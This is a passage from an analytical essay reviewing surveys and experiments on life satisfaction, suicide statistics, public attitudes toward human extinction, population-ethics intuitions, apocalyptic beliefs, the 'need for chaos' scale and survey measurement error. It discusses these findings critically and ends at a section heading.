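Psychologists use a related item in a standard measure of life satisfaction. *Sources of Inequality at Birth* (2026) gives one large survey's version, which is whether people would change almost nothing if they could live their lives again. This is closer to a measure of regret. Franklin wanted to live his life again even though he would have changed several things. Someone whose illness made their life miserable might be unable to think of anything they could have done differently.

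Asking people directly whether they would relive their lives would be better, but the answers would still be hard to interpret. A woman who has had a good life may say no because once was enough, while another who has had a bad life may say yes because otherwise her children would not exist. And if people would not remember the first time, it isn't clear what they would gain from the second that they have not already had.

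In a study of 17 countries that Matthew Nock and colleagues published in 2008, about 9 per cent of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide at some point. This is close to MacAskill's estimate of the share of people with lives below neutral, but the two numbers measure different things. The 9 per cent includes people who considered suicide during a brief period in an otherwise happy life, and it leaves out people who have felt for decades that life is not worth living but whose religion rules out even considering suicide.

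Deaths by suicide are an even worse guide to how many people have lives worth living. The World Health Organization puts them at more than 700,000 a year, or a little over one death in a hundred, but people also stay alive because they fear death, because others depend on them, or because they believe suicide is wrong.

A suicide does not show that the person's life was not worth continuing. Many people act during a crisis that would have passed or an illness that distorts how they see the future, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Suicide rates often fall when a country restricts access to a common means, even though this makes nobody's life better. Officials in some countries also record many suicides as accidents. Nationally, suicide rates do not simply follow happiness rankings. Finland ranks high in happiness but has long had a suicide rate above the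 world average.

### Whether people overrate their lives

The survey evidence gives some idea of how large the bias Benatar describes would have to be for lives that people rate as good to be bad. The median country's score is 5.9. If the neutral point is 2, people there would have to overrate their lives by nearly four points on average for the true average to be below neutral. If the neutral point is 5, overrating them by one point would be enough.

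These surveys provide no evidence of a four-point error. In Egypt, the average answer was nearly three points higher on one question than on another, but we cannot tell which average is more accurate. In Canada and the United States, average answers to the two questions hardly differ, even when they come from different surveys, so random error is a less likely explanation there, although the same optimism could raise both scores.

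Benatar could argue that the error is in the neutral point instead. When the British respondents said that life would be worth living at 1 out of 10, they may have been expressing an attachment to life that has little to do with how good it is. If so, their answer of about 5 to the other question would be the better guide, and nearly half the world would be below neutral. But someone who thinks there is more to life than satisfaction will find the low answers sensible. Both explanations fit the figures, so a pessimist and an optimist can each find support in the same survey.

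The skipping research is more useful here because it depends less on memory and on comparisons with other people. It supports part of Benatar's argument, that much of ordinary life is so tedious or unpleasant that people would rather skip it, and someone who rates their life a 7 may not be thinking about that. But people wanted to skip a similar share of the previous day when they looked back on it, which gives little sign that they had begun to remember it too fondly, though they might still misremember a decade. In Killingsworth's thesis, the good periods outweighed the bad ones, but by less than an optimist might expect.

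The evidence supports a weaker claim than Benatar's. People probably overlook many of the bad parts of their lives, but nobody has shown that most lives are worse than nothing for the people living them. The evidence also doesn't challenge his higher standard for starting a life, since hardly any of these questions were about that.

A minority of lives are still bad by the standards people themselves give, and this affects his comparison of having a child to Russian roulette. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills one time in six. On Grilo's distribution, one-sixth of the world's people would fall below a neutral point of about 2.2. In Britain, where about 1 per cent of people score below 2, the risk looks much smaller. However, these are ratings at a single time. More people will be this dissatisfied at some point in their lives, and fewer will be throughout.

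In Afghanistan, where the average is 1.45, most people are probably below 2. Whether that makes most lives there worse than nothing depends on where Afghans would put the neutral point, and none of the eight estimates is based on asking them.

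## Experiments on how bad people think extinction would be

Wellbeing surveys are a poor guide to what people think of extinction, because someone can be satisfied with their own life and not mind whether humanity outlasts them. Psychologists have only recently begun to ask about extinction directly. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) began by asking 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant "definitely bad", the average answer was 5.6.

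The other 22 per cent may include people who are indifferent to extinction as well as people who think it would be good, since "not bad" covers both. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) separated the two groups by offering three answers.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 (185 people) | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
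| China, 2023 (143 people) | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| US, 2024 (251 people) | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

Among people who did not call extinction bad, about four times as many said "neither" as said "good" in the United States, and more than twice as many did in China. Only about 42 people in the three samples chose "good", too few to learn much about.

The question doesn't show why people chose "neither". Some seem to have leaned towards "bad". When the 2024 sample rated extinction from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad), nearly 74 per cent answered above the midpoint, although only 66 per cent had just called it bad. Others may think that an outcome cannot be bad if it is worse for nobody, or expect the future to contain as much misery as happiness, or not care what happens after they die.

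People most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die as reasons for thinking extinction would be bad. Most had imagined a catastrophe with great suffering. People thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad.

### Testing Parfit's prediction

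Parfit expected most people to think the step from peace to the death of 99 per cent of people worse than the step from there to extinction. Schubert and colleagues tested this with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent dying and extinction. The researchers counted people who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

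In the main experiment, researchers randomly divided 1,251 British people into five groups, including a control group that saw only the outcomes. They repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also ran two of the conditions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. The table shows the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

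| Condition | British | American | Oxford students | Focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. The other conditions help to explain why.

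The zebra condition still involves the loss of a species, but people presumably feel less sympathy for each zebra than for each human, so the end of the species becomes a larger part of what they find bad about the catastrophe. This doesn't mean they care more about the survival of zebras than about ours.

In the sterilisation condition, the catastrophe leaves humans unable to have children instead of killing them. If people had judged the first difference greater only because of the deaths, most should now have chosen the second, but more than half still chose the first. They may have been thinking of everyone who would want children and be unable to have them, since sterilising the first 80 per cent affects four times as many of these people as sterilising the rest. The condition is therefore not a good test of what people think of voluntary extinction.

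The effect of sterilisation was also weaker in the United States. If it had no effect there, a difference as large as the one between 19 and 29 per cent would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Combining the British and American samples gives 39 per cent with sterilisation and 22 per cent without it. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

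The reminder was that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, which extinction would rule out. People could have worked this out for themselves, but in both countries the reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so many people in the control groups had probably not thought about the lost future at all. However, the instruction to "remember to consider" the long term may have led some people to guess which answer the researchers expected.

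Even the control question doesn't measure how much weight people give to extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and the larger one kills the remaining 1.6 billion as well. Suppose someone thinks the end of humanity is as bad as 4 billion deaths, on top of the deaths themselves. For them, the second difference is as bad as 5.6 billion deaths, so they would say that the first is greater. The experiment would count them as not finding extinction uniquely bad, even though they think it makes the second difference three and a half times as bad as the deaths alone would.

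The people who work on or care most about existential risk gave Parfit's answer without prompting. This suggests that the question measures something that affects what people do. But only 28 of them answered the question in the control condition, and many had probably already met Parfit's argument.

### What people expect of the future

In the first American study, people who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This doesn't show that hope for the future makes extinction seem worse, because a cheerful temperament might influence both answers. People who described themselves as more optimistic in general also judged extinction to be worse, but the correlation was weaker (0.32).

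The very good future condition provides better evidence because the researchers assigned people to it at random. The researchers told them that if humanity survived, even after losing 80 per cent of its members, it would live for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness. In the talk *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) called this a very strong manipulation. It guarantees that humanity recovers, makes the future wonderful, and adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. We therefore can't tell how much of the effect came from the quality of the future, or whether a future slightly better than the present would have made much difference.

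Most people don't expect a utopia. The Americans in the first study thought the future would be about as good as the present, and Schubert mentioned another preliminary study in which people expected it to be slightly worse. He found this encouraging, because it might be easier to inform people about the future than to change a deep moral conviction. But informing them requires knowing how good the future will be, and optimists and pessimists who have studied the question for years still disagree.

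The experiments show that people see extinction as worse when they are told the future would be wonderful. None of the conditions described a bad future, so the experiments did not test whether people who expected a miserable one would see extinction as a relief.

### The people who ranked the outcomes differently

In the British control group, 17 per cent of people gave a ranking other than no catastrophe first and extinction last, so they never answered the question about the two differences. Among Oxford students in the control condition, 34 per cent did the same. When asked about such people after his talk, Schubert said that online surveys always produce some answers that are hard to understand, and that he wouldn't read too much into them.

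Some of these participants may have meant what they said, since careless answers should be about equally common in every condition and the unexpected rankings were not. Only 10 per cent of the British participants gave one when the victims were zebras, and promising a very good future reduced the share among the Oxford students from 34 to 15 per cent. Perhaps some participants thought it would be kinder for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in the ruins, or thought the world would be better with far fewer people. Unfortunately, the experiment ended there for anyone who did not rank extinction as the worst outcome.

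The main results hold even if we include these people and count them as not finding extinction uniquely bad. The British figures then become 19 per cent in the control group, 40 with zebras, 38 with sterilisation, 39 with the reminder and 67 with the very good future.

### How likely extinction must be to come first

Thinking that extinction would be terrible does not settle how much to spend on preventing it. Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely they thought extinction was this century, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. Among Americans, the median estimate was 5 per cent and the median threshold was 30 per cent. In China, the medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

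These answers are hard to reconcile with others from the same people. About 71 per cent of the first American sample required a higher risk than they thought existed, which implies that prevention should not be the top priority. Yet 63 per cent agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society, so at least a third of the sample must have given both answers.

People more readily agree that something should come first when the question mentions no alternatives. When the 2024 sample ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. The ranks people gave it were more spread out than if they had chosen them at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

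Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two ways. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This was meant to make them notice how much worse it would be to lose the whole world, and it lowered the median risk they required from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But they gave extinction about the same priority over issues such as health care and education as the others did, averaging 0.64 compared with 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

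In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in calculating expected value. Most of them learned the method, but their priorities were almost identical to those of people without the training. The training mainly lowered their estimates of how likely extinction was, to a median of 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the untrained group.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, an abstract of this research, concludes that such priorities seem relatively fixed and "hard to change by reason-based interventions". That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Unlike Schubert's reminder, neither experiment gave people an argument about what humanity would lose. The priorities also don't look very stable. The untrained group in the second experiment favoured current issues (−0.68 on average), while the control group in the first had favoured extinction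 prevention (+0.54). The experiments were only two months apart and asked similar questions, so something about the samples or the preceding questions apparently mattered more than either intervention.

People who put health care first have not necessarily misjudged the expected value, either. A 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people means 400 million expected deaths, or about 4 million a year over a century. More than 60 million people die every year from other causes. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could reasonably prioritise reducing those deaths, unless extinction risk were much cheaper to reduce. The case for putting extinction first is far stronger if the loss of future generations also counts. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not closely examine how much people favour those who already exist.

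### Weighing happiness against suffering

Whether losing future generations is bad depends partly on how their happiness compares with their suffering. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 people, on how the public weighs the two. People were asked to imagine a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some of whom always feel as if they are falling in love, while the rest always feel as if they are being tortured. On average, they said that about 76 per cent of the inhabitants would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. When each inhabitant had both kinds of experience, the average answer was that 75 per cent of their time would have to be happy.

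This suggests that people want three times as much happiness as suffering, but they may think that torture is more intense than falling in love. Another experiment therefore described mild happiness and mild suffering as exactly equal in intensity. The average fell to about 62 per cent. The most common answer was 51 per cent, which is what someone who weighed the two equally would say. Over a third of people gave happiness and suffering equal or almost equal weight, and most of the rest wanted a larger majority to be happy, so the average does not represent a shared view.

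Even this group may not give extra weight to suffering. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the study. Reinstein's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 Population ethical intuitions* reports that one of them, Stijn Bruers, suspected that the wording might have affected the answers. People may want a clear majority of happy inhabitants before they call a world "overall positive", and a clear majority of unhappy ones before they call it "overall negative". Someone who answered this way would be giving happiness and suffering equal weight.

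Another experiment supports his suspicion. It introduced a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the greatest bliss), and varied how happy and unhappy the inhabitants were. The third column below shows the share of inhabitants who would have to be happy for the sum to be positive, if "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share needed for a positive sum | Average answer |
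|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | Just over 50% | 72% |
| Mild | Mild | Just over 50% | 65% |
| Mild | Extreme | Just over 99% | 82% |
| Extreme | Mild | Just under 1% | 62% |

If people were adding up welfare and giving extra weight to suffering, every answer would be higher than the figure needed for a positive sum. But in the third case the answer is much lower. A world with 82 mildly happy people for every 18 in extreme agony has a sum of 82 − 1,800 = −1,718, and people on average considered this about good enough. They seem to have been influenced more by which group was larger than by how intensely each group felt. That makes it risky to use ratios like 3 to 1 in calculations about the value of the future.

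People are also more cautious when they imagine creating a world than when they judge an existing one. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a finding that people wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. This may show that they judge acts differently from outcomes, or that they feel responsible for suffering they cause but not for suffering that already exists. The finding is not evidence that they would want to end an existing world with a lower ratio.

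### Whether more happy people make the world better

Caviola and colleagues also tested whether people accept the procreation asymmetry, on which an extra happy life adds no value. Participants imagined a world of a million people with neutral lives and judged how adding one more person would change it. On a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better), they gave an average rating of 5.1 to adding a happy person (+100) and 3.1 to adding an unhappy one (−100). On average, they thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy person worsened it.

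A second study, with 369 people, found the same symmetry whether the world was empty or already contained 10 billion people. The effects were larger in the empty world, where one blissful person scored 5.6 and one miserable person 2.4. Caviola and colleagues also describe a survey by Dean Spears in which nearly three quarters of people thought a future child's happiness and suffering were both relevant to whether a couple should have the child. Only 15 per cent thought that just the suffering was relevant.

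This is fairly good evidence that most people do not accept the asymmetry in its strict form. But the added person in these experiments enjoyed the greatest bliss imaginable, and few future people are likely to be that happy. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better if "a happy person" comes into existence, the average answer was 4.5 out of 7, not far above the midpoint. Bruers also expects support for the asymmetry to rise when people see that rejecting it can lead to something like the repugnant conclusion.

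People's enthusiasm for extra happy lives also fades as the numbers grow. Caviola and colleagues asked which of two happy civilisations would be better, one with ten times as many people as the other. People preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000, but preferred 1 billion to 10 billion, even though the researchers had told them that overcrowding and shortages would not be a problem. When asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation with extra planets available, people gave a median answer of 1.5 million. On the total view, a much larger happy population would be far better.

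The median answer for an *unhappy* civilisation was 100 people, though zero would seem better. Caviola and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that people may value humanity's existence for its own sake. If so, many people oppose extinction for reasons closer to Frick's than to the total view.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tested this idea more directly in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*. They compared a humanity of 1 million people at a time that lasts for 300,000 years with one of 1 billion people at a time that lasts for 300 years. The total number of people and the total happiness were the same. People preferred the longer history, as one would expect if they value humanity's continuation in itself. But people also seem to like civilisations of about a million, so some may have chosen the longer history for its smaller population. Comparing populations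 of more similar size would help to separate the two preferences.

### How much the experiments can show

Nearly all these studies recruited people through websites that pay small sums for completing surveys. The British sample in the Parfit experiment was only 35 per cent female. Such an imbalance could affect results, since women required more happiness than men did (78 per cent against 72) in the experiment about torture and falling in love. In China, 59 of the 202 recruits failed an attention check. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to whole countries, though these problems matter less for comparisons between randomly assigned groups from the same sample.

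Checks meant to remove careless participants can also remove people with unusual views. In one of Caviola's experiments, participants had to accept that lives above zero on the happiness scale are worth living and that lives below zero are not. The main analysis excluded the 16 people who rejected the first assumption and the 67 who rejected the second. Some had probably misread the question, but a follower of Benatar might reject the first assumption on principle, and someone who believes that every life is precious might reject the second. In another experiment, 159 of 622 recruits failed to say that a person at zero feels neither good nor bad, although the instructions had said so, and 96 of them thought that such a person would be extremely unhappy. This is another reason to be cautious when interpreting answers near the bottom of a life satisfaction scale.

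Replication is also a concern. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, found that roughly half of the results they examined replicated, and that the median effect was much smaller in the replications. The results of the Parfit experiment seem more likely to replicate than most, because the very good future had a large effect in all three samples of people with no special interest in extinction, though the same team ran all three. Coleman's surveys confirm that most people think extinction is bad, but they share an author with the earlier work. Reinstein searched for follow-ups to the study of population ethics and found none. Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* describes a planned project to study public reactions to extinction more systematically, including those of people who are indifferent to it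 or welcome it.

Even if these results replicate perfectly, they only show what people think, and people can be wrong. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask whether a conflict between utilitarianism and our intuitions is a problem for the theory or for the intuitions. Experiments can help answer this when they reveal why people hold an intuition. If someone changes their mind about extinction when reminded that survivors could have descendants, their first answer probably overlooked something relevant. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful reflection might lead more people to find extinction uniquely bad. They also found that people who did better on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were more likely to hold this view.

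But the reminder was one-sided. It didn't mention that some of those descendants would be miserable, or that nobody would be deprived if the happy ones never existed. People who heard both sides might reach a different conclusion. Philosophers who have thought about extinction for decades still disagree, and being good at puzzles with correct answers doesn't obviously make someone a better judge of whether we have a reason to create a life because it would be happy.

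The experiments are more clearly useful when a philosopher appeals to what most people believe. Benatar argued that it would be bizarre to think the world worse for lacking the pleasures of creatures who don't exist. Yet people in Caviola's study thought an empty world would be considerably better with one blissful person in it, which implies that it is worse without that person. Benatar can reply that these people are mistaken, but he can't then cite popular agreement as support for his asymmetry.

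## Surveys of who expects, fears or welcomes the end

Many people believe that the world will end soon, and some of them look forward to it. For *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,488 people in the United States and Canada, including 1,409 Americans in the main study. Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9 per cent of those Americans thought the world would end in their lifetime.

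Younger people were more likely to think so, which is partly to be expected because they have more years left for it to happen. But the belief did not decline with age among evangelical Protestants, and it may have risen with age among Muslims.

The figure is only a rough guide to the whole country. The researchers recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people to compare them, and a sample built this way can greatly over-represent small groups. A Pew Research Center survey produced a higher figure. Aaron Earls of Lifeway Research reports that 39 per cent of Americans, including a quarter of those with no religion, told Pew "we are living in the end times". However, someone can believe that the end times have begun and still expect them to last for centuries.

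### What people mean by the end

In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others think of a comet destroying the Earth, the collapse of civilisation, or its transformation into a utopia. We therefore don't know how many of the 28.9 per cent expect humanity to die out.

The researchers' questionnaire measures five beliefs about the end: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural power will cause it, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will turn out good or bad. The last measures whether people expect a good outcome, which is different from wanting humanity to end. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, says that evangelicals and Muslims tended to see the end more positively than others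 did, as a necessary step towards something better. Nonreligious people, who mostly expect nothing to come afterwards, did not see it positively.

Torres has argued that nearly all the world's religions are incompatible with human extinction in the biological sense, because they teach that people have immortal souls and a part to play in a cosmic plan. An evangelical who looks forward to the righteous living forever on a restored Earth might agree with Benatar that the end will be good, even though Benatar would prefer that there were no people at all.

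The word "accept" causes similar confusion because it can mean agreeing that something will happen or being willing to let it happen. PsyPost describes five studies in which people who believed in an immortal soul were more accepting of scenarios in which the world ends. In the last study, 74 people read an article that put the end 50 to 200 years away, and the believers agreed with the article more.

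### Beliefs about the end and support for drastic action

Billet and his co-authors also asked each American about one kind of global risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw these risks as more serious and were more willing to support extreme action against them, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. People who thought God would cause it were less willing, which makes sense if they believe no policy could prevent what God has planned.

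UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now?* notes that earlier research portrayed believers in an imminent end as caring less about the future. These results suggest that many of them care a lot, although the survey cannot show that the beliefs cause the attitudes. For example, an anxious person might both expect the end and fear every risk on the list. The researchers controlled for neuroticism and several other traits but could not rule out every such explanation.

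StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how serious people thought the risks were, and about 16 per cent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. These are moderate relationships, equivalent to correlations of about 0.4. The article contrasts them with political conservatism, which explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in end-of-world beliefs. But that figure is for the beliefs, not for views of risk, so the contrast doesn't show that these beliefs matter more than politics.

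People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also gave more support to extreme action against it, which puzzled the researchers. The actions on offer may partly explain this. They were spending 10 per cent of GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. Someone who longs for a new world might support the third whether or not it reduced any risk. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, which would raise their scores on both measures. StudyFinds reports that Muslims had the highest average on all five dimensions, which might reflect their beliefs, this habit of agreeing, or both.

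### The need for chaos

Other researchers have asked people whether they want to tear society down. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, define the need for chaos as a desire to start afresh by destroying the established order. They measure it by asking people to rate seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One says that society should be burned to the ground, and another reads "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things."

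The statement most relevant to human survival describes a fantasy in which a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. Even this fantasy stops short of extinction, and the person who has it presumably expects to survive. In Parfit's terms, it is closer to wanting a war that kills 99 per cent of people than one that kills everyone.

Estimates of how many people have a need for chaos vary widely because they count different things.

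- Arceneaux told Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* that it was about 15 per cent of some 5,000 Americans in a study he and others published in 2021. About 5 per cent seemed to want mayhem for its own sake, and the other 10 per cent, whom he calls rebuilders, thought society was too broken to fix.
- Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Chaos Agents* (2024) quotes an article in which Petersen puts the share at nearly a third.
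- The podcast People Who Read People gives a figure of around 40 per cent, but this includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed with statements such as the one about letting institutions burn.

Average scores, however, are low. In a sample of 1,004 Americans, the mean was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 on the original scale from 1 to 7. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, gave a translation to 817 German speakers, and the most common answer to each of the seven statements was 1. The average for the fantasy about wiping out most of humanity was 1.60. Agreeing with it even slightly meant answering at least 5, four points above the minimum, so at most 15 per cent can have agreed. The true share is probably much lower, because it would be 15 per cent only if everyone else had answered 1.

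#### A wish or a mood

It is hard to tell whether people who agree with these statements want what they describe or are just angry. One statement about political and social institutions reads, "I cannot help thinking 'just let them all burn'". That describes a thought that comes to mind, as it does for many people after watching the news. Arceneaux says the rebuilders want society to start over but don't want to hurt anyone. Burning society to the ground would hurt people, so they presumably don't mean it literally.

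Some evidence suggests a more serious attitude. When Petersen and his co-authors gave the same people the questions again, between about five weeks and ten months later, the two sets of scores correlated at around 0.7. A passing mood would not last that long, though resentment might. Bertrams and Krispenz found that high scorers were more inclined to justify political violence (a correlation of 0.48) and to say they would support illegal or violent action for their group (0.35).

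But their study also gives a reason to doubt that people meant every word. It included two statements in favour of order, one of which was that a society with clear rules is better than one where everything is allowed. Anyone who truly wanted to burn society down should reject these, yet the answers were only weakly related to the rest of the scale. Bertrams and Krispenz suggest that the two statements instead measure how much people want order. That may be right, but it would still be odd for people who want to destroy society not to object to clear rules.

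The best-documented thing that high scorers are willing to do, sharing political rumours, is fairly minor. Petersen and colleagues showed people real rumours, such as one that Barack Obama was running a shadow government, and asked whether they might share them. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the need for chaos scored about 10 percentage points higher on willingness to share. They were willing to spread rumours about both parties, including their own. Their stated reasons included mobilising people against groups they disliked and amusing their friends. They were slightly less likely than others to say they chose a rumour because it was close to the truth.

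#### Losing status

Petersen and his co-authors think the need for chaos arises when people who crave status feel that they are losing it. If they cannot rise within the existing order, they may hope to do better after its collapse. In the American surveys, high scores were most strongly associated with feeling that one had personally lost status, more than with feeling that one's group had. Black men had the highest scores on average, but the link between feeling that one's status was under threat and wanting chaos was strongest among white men.

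In the German-speaking study, the need for chaos was only weakly related to status. People placed themselves on a ladder from the bottom of society to the top, and their position had a correlation of −0.10 with the need for chaos, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation. Because the theory is about whether people feel they are losing status, and the ladder measures only where they think they stand, this result is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. Arceneaux also told Science News that in surveys during the 2024 American election, scores were raised both among people who thought their status was low and among those who thought it was high. A simple correlation would largely miss this pattern, because the raised scores at the two ends would offset each other.

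If the theory is right, most of these people want a better position in society, which human extinction would not give them, so they are not pessimists about human life.

### Antinatalism, personality and depression

In 2021 the philosopher Philipp Schönegger reported that members of the public who scored higher on Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) or psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) agreed more with antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. People who were more depressed also agreed with it more, and depression statistically explained part of the link between the other two traits and antinatalism. A follow-up study found the same pattern.

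Antinatalism needs an answer even if it is a symptom of its believers' mood, because their mood doesn't affect whether Benatar's asymmetry is true. We would check a depressed mathematician's proof rather than dismiss it. Bradley's and Harman's objections to Benatar's table would likewise be just as good if every antinatalist were cheerful and kind.

The findings are more relevant to Benatar's quality-of-life argument, which relies on how people judge the badness of pain and disappointment against the value of love and success. Depression can distort that judgement. Benatar would say that ordinary optimism distorts it too, and the correlation by itself doesn't show whose view is more accurate. The link with callousness is more surprising, since Benatar presents his view as compassionate. Perhaps some people agree that nobody should have children mainly out of dislike for people, rather than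 for Benatar's reasons.

A correlation between depression and antinatalism also does not show that most antinatalists are depressed. Suppose that 100 people in every 1,000 are depressed, and that 10 per cent of them are antinatalists, compared with 3 per cent of everyone else. Depressed people would then be more than three times as likely to hold the view, but of the 37 antinatalists, 10 would be depressed and 27 would not.

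### A vote with coloured buttons

In May 2026 the polling company YouGov put a puzzle that had become popular online to 562 American adults. *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) asked them to imagine that everyone in the world must privately press a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. If less than half do, only those who pressed red survive. In the survey, 64 per cent chose blue, 19 per cent chose red, and 17 per cent were not sure.

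The puzzle is mainly about trust and self-sacrifice, so this result does not show that a fifth of Americans would let billions of people die. Anyone who presses red is certain to survive, so no one dies if everyone presses it. People might choose red because they are afraid, because they think everyone else will see that red is safe, or because they expect blue to win easily whatever they choose. People who press blue risk their own lives to protect others who might press it, such as small children.

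The red-or-blue button poll cannot measure a wish for extinction, because no result of the vote would kill everyone. If blue loses, the people who pressed blue die, but those who pressed red, more than half of humanity, survive. The deadliest result, with blue just short of half, would kill a little over 4 billion people.

YouGov asked another 550 people the same question with yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red. The results were similar, with 62 per cent choosing yellow and 24 per cent purple, and chance could easily account for the differences. The results for Republicans and independents differed more between the two versions, but each group had only about 150 to 200 people, so it is safer not to explain either change. Among Republicans, 49 per cent chose blue and 63 per cent chose yellow, which might be because blue is the colour of the Democratic Party. Among independents,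 the share fell by the same amount, from 66 to 52 per cent, for no obvious reason.

### Asking philosophers

Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited professors and students to take an anonymous survey of about 50 questions by Torres and others. Philosophers are used to distinguishing one question from another, but they were soon arguing in the comments about the survey's wording.

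One of the statements was that a world without humanity "would, all things considered, be good". A commenter pointed out that this could mean better than nothing at all, or better than a world with humans in it. Someone who thinks forests and animals are good, but that people make the world better still, should agree on the first reading and disagree on the second. Another statement was that extinction would probably result from "bad decisions and incompetent actions". A second commenter objected that someone who favoured extinction would think such decisions wise.

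A third commenter had answered "neither agree nor disagree" to many, perhaps most, of the questions because they seemed to require knowledge of the future that nobody has. In the results, his answers would look the same as those of someone who thought extinction was neither good nor bad. The survey was open to anyone who saw the announcement and was willing to spend 15 minutes on it, so people with strong views about extinction were probably more likely to take part. Its results would be a poor guide to how common any view is among philosophers, though they could show which views tend to go together.

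### Why rare opinions are hard to count

Very unusual opinions are hard to measure, even with a perfectly worded question, because some people click without reading and others give outrageous answers for fun. When Pew tested an opt-in online panel, 12 per cent of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true figure is close to zero.

Suppose that 0.5 per cent of people sincerely want humanity to end, and that 3 per cent of survey respondents answer carelessly. Out of 10,000 respondents, 300 are careless, and about 49 of the other 9,700 say they want humanity to end. The survey's result then depends on how the 300 careless respondents answer.

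| What the 300 careless people do | False yes answers | All yes answers | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say no | 0 | 49 | 0.5% |
| Choose yes or no at random | 150 | 199 | 2.0% |
| All say yes as a joke | 300 | 349 | 3.5% |

If careless respondents choose at random, the survey result is four times the true rate, and three quarters of the people who seem to want humanity to end do not want that. If they are joking, the result is seven times the true rate. The same carelessness would hardly affect a question on which opinion is evenly divided. If half of the careful respondents say yes, random answers leave the result at 50 per cent.

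Surveying more people doesn't help. With 100,000 people, the estimate would be more precise, but it would still be close to 2 per cent.

Researchers try to remove careless participants with attention checks. Bertrams and Krispenz told people to select a particular answer on a five-point scale, and at the end asked whether they had taken part seriously, stressing that the answer would not affect their pay. Five people failed the check and three admitted they had not been serious. Someone clicking at random has a one in five chance of passing a check like this. In the example above, the check would leave about 60 of the 300 random clickers and lower the apparent rate from 2.0 to about 0.8 per cent. But it would not catch the jokers, who read the questions carefully and could easily follow the instruction.

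#### False connections between rare opinions

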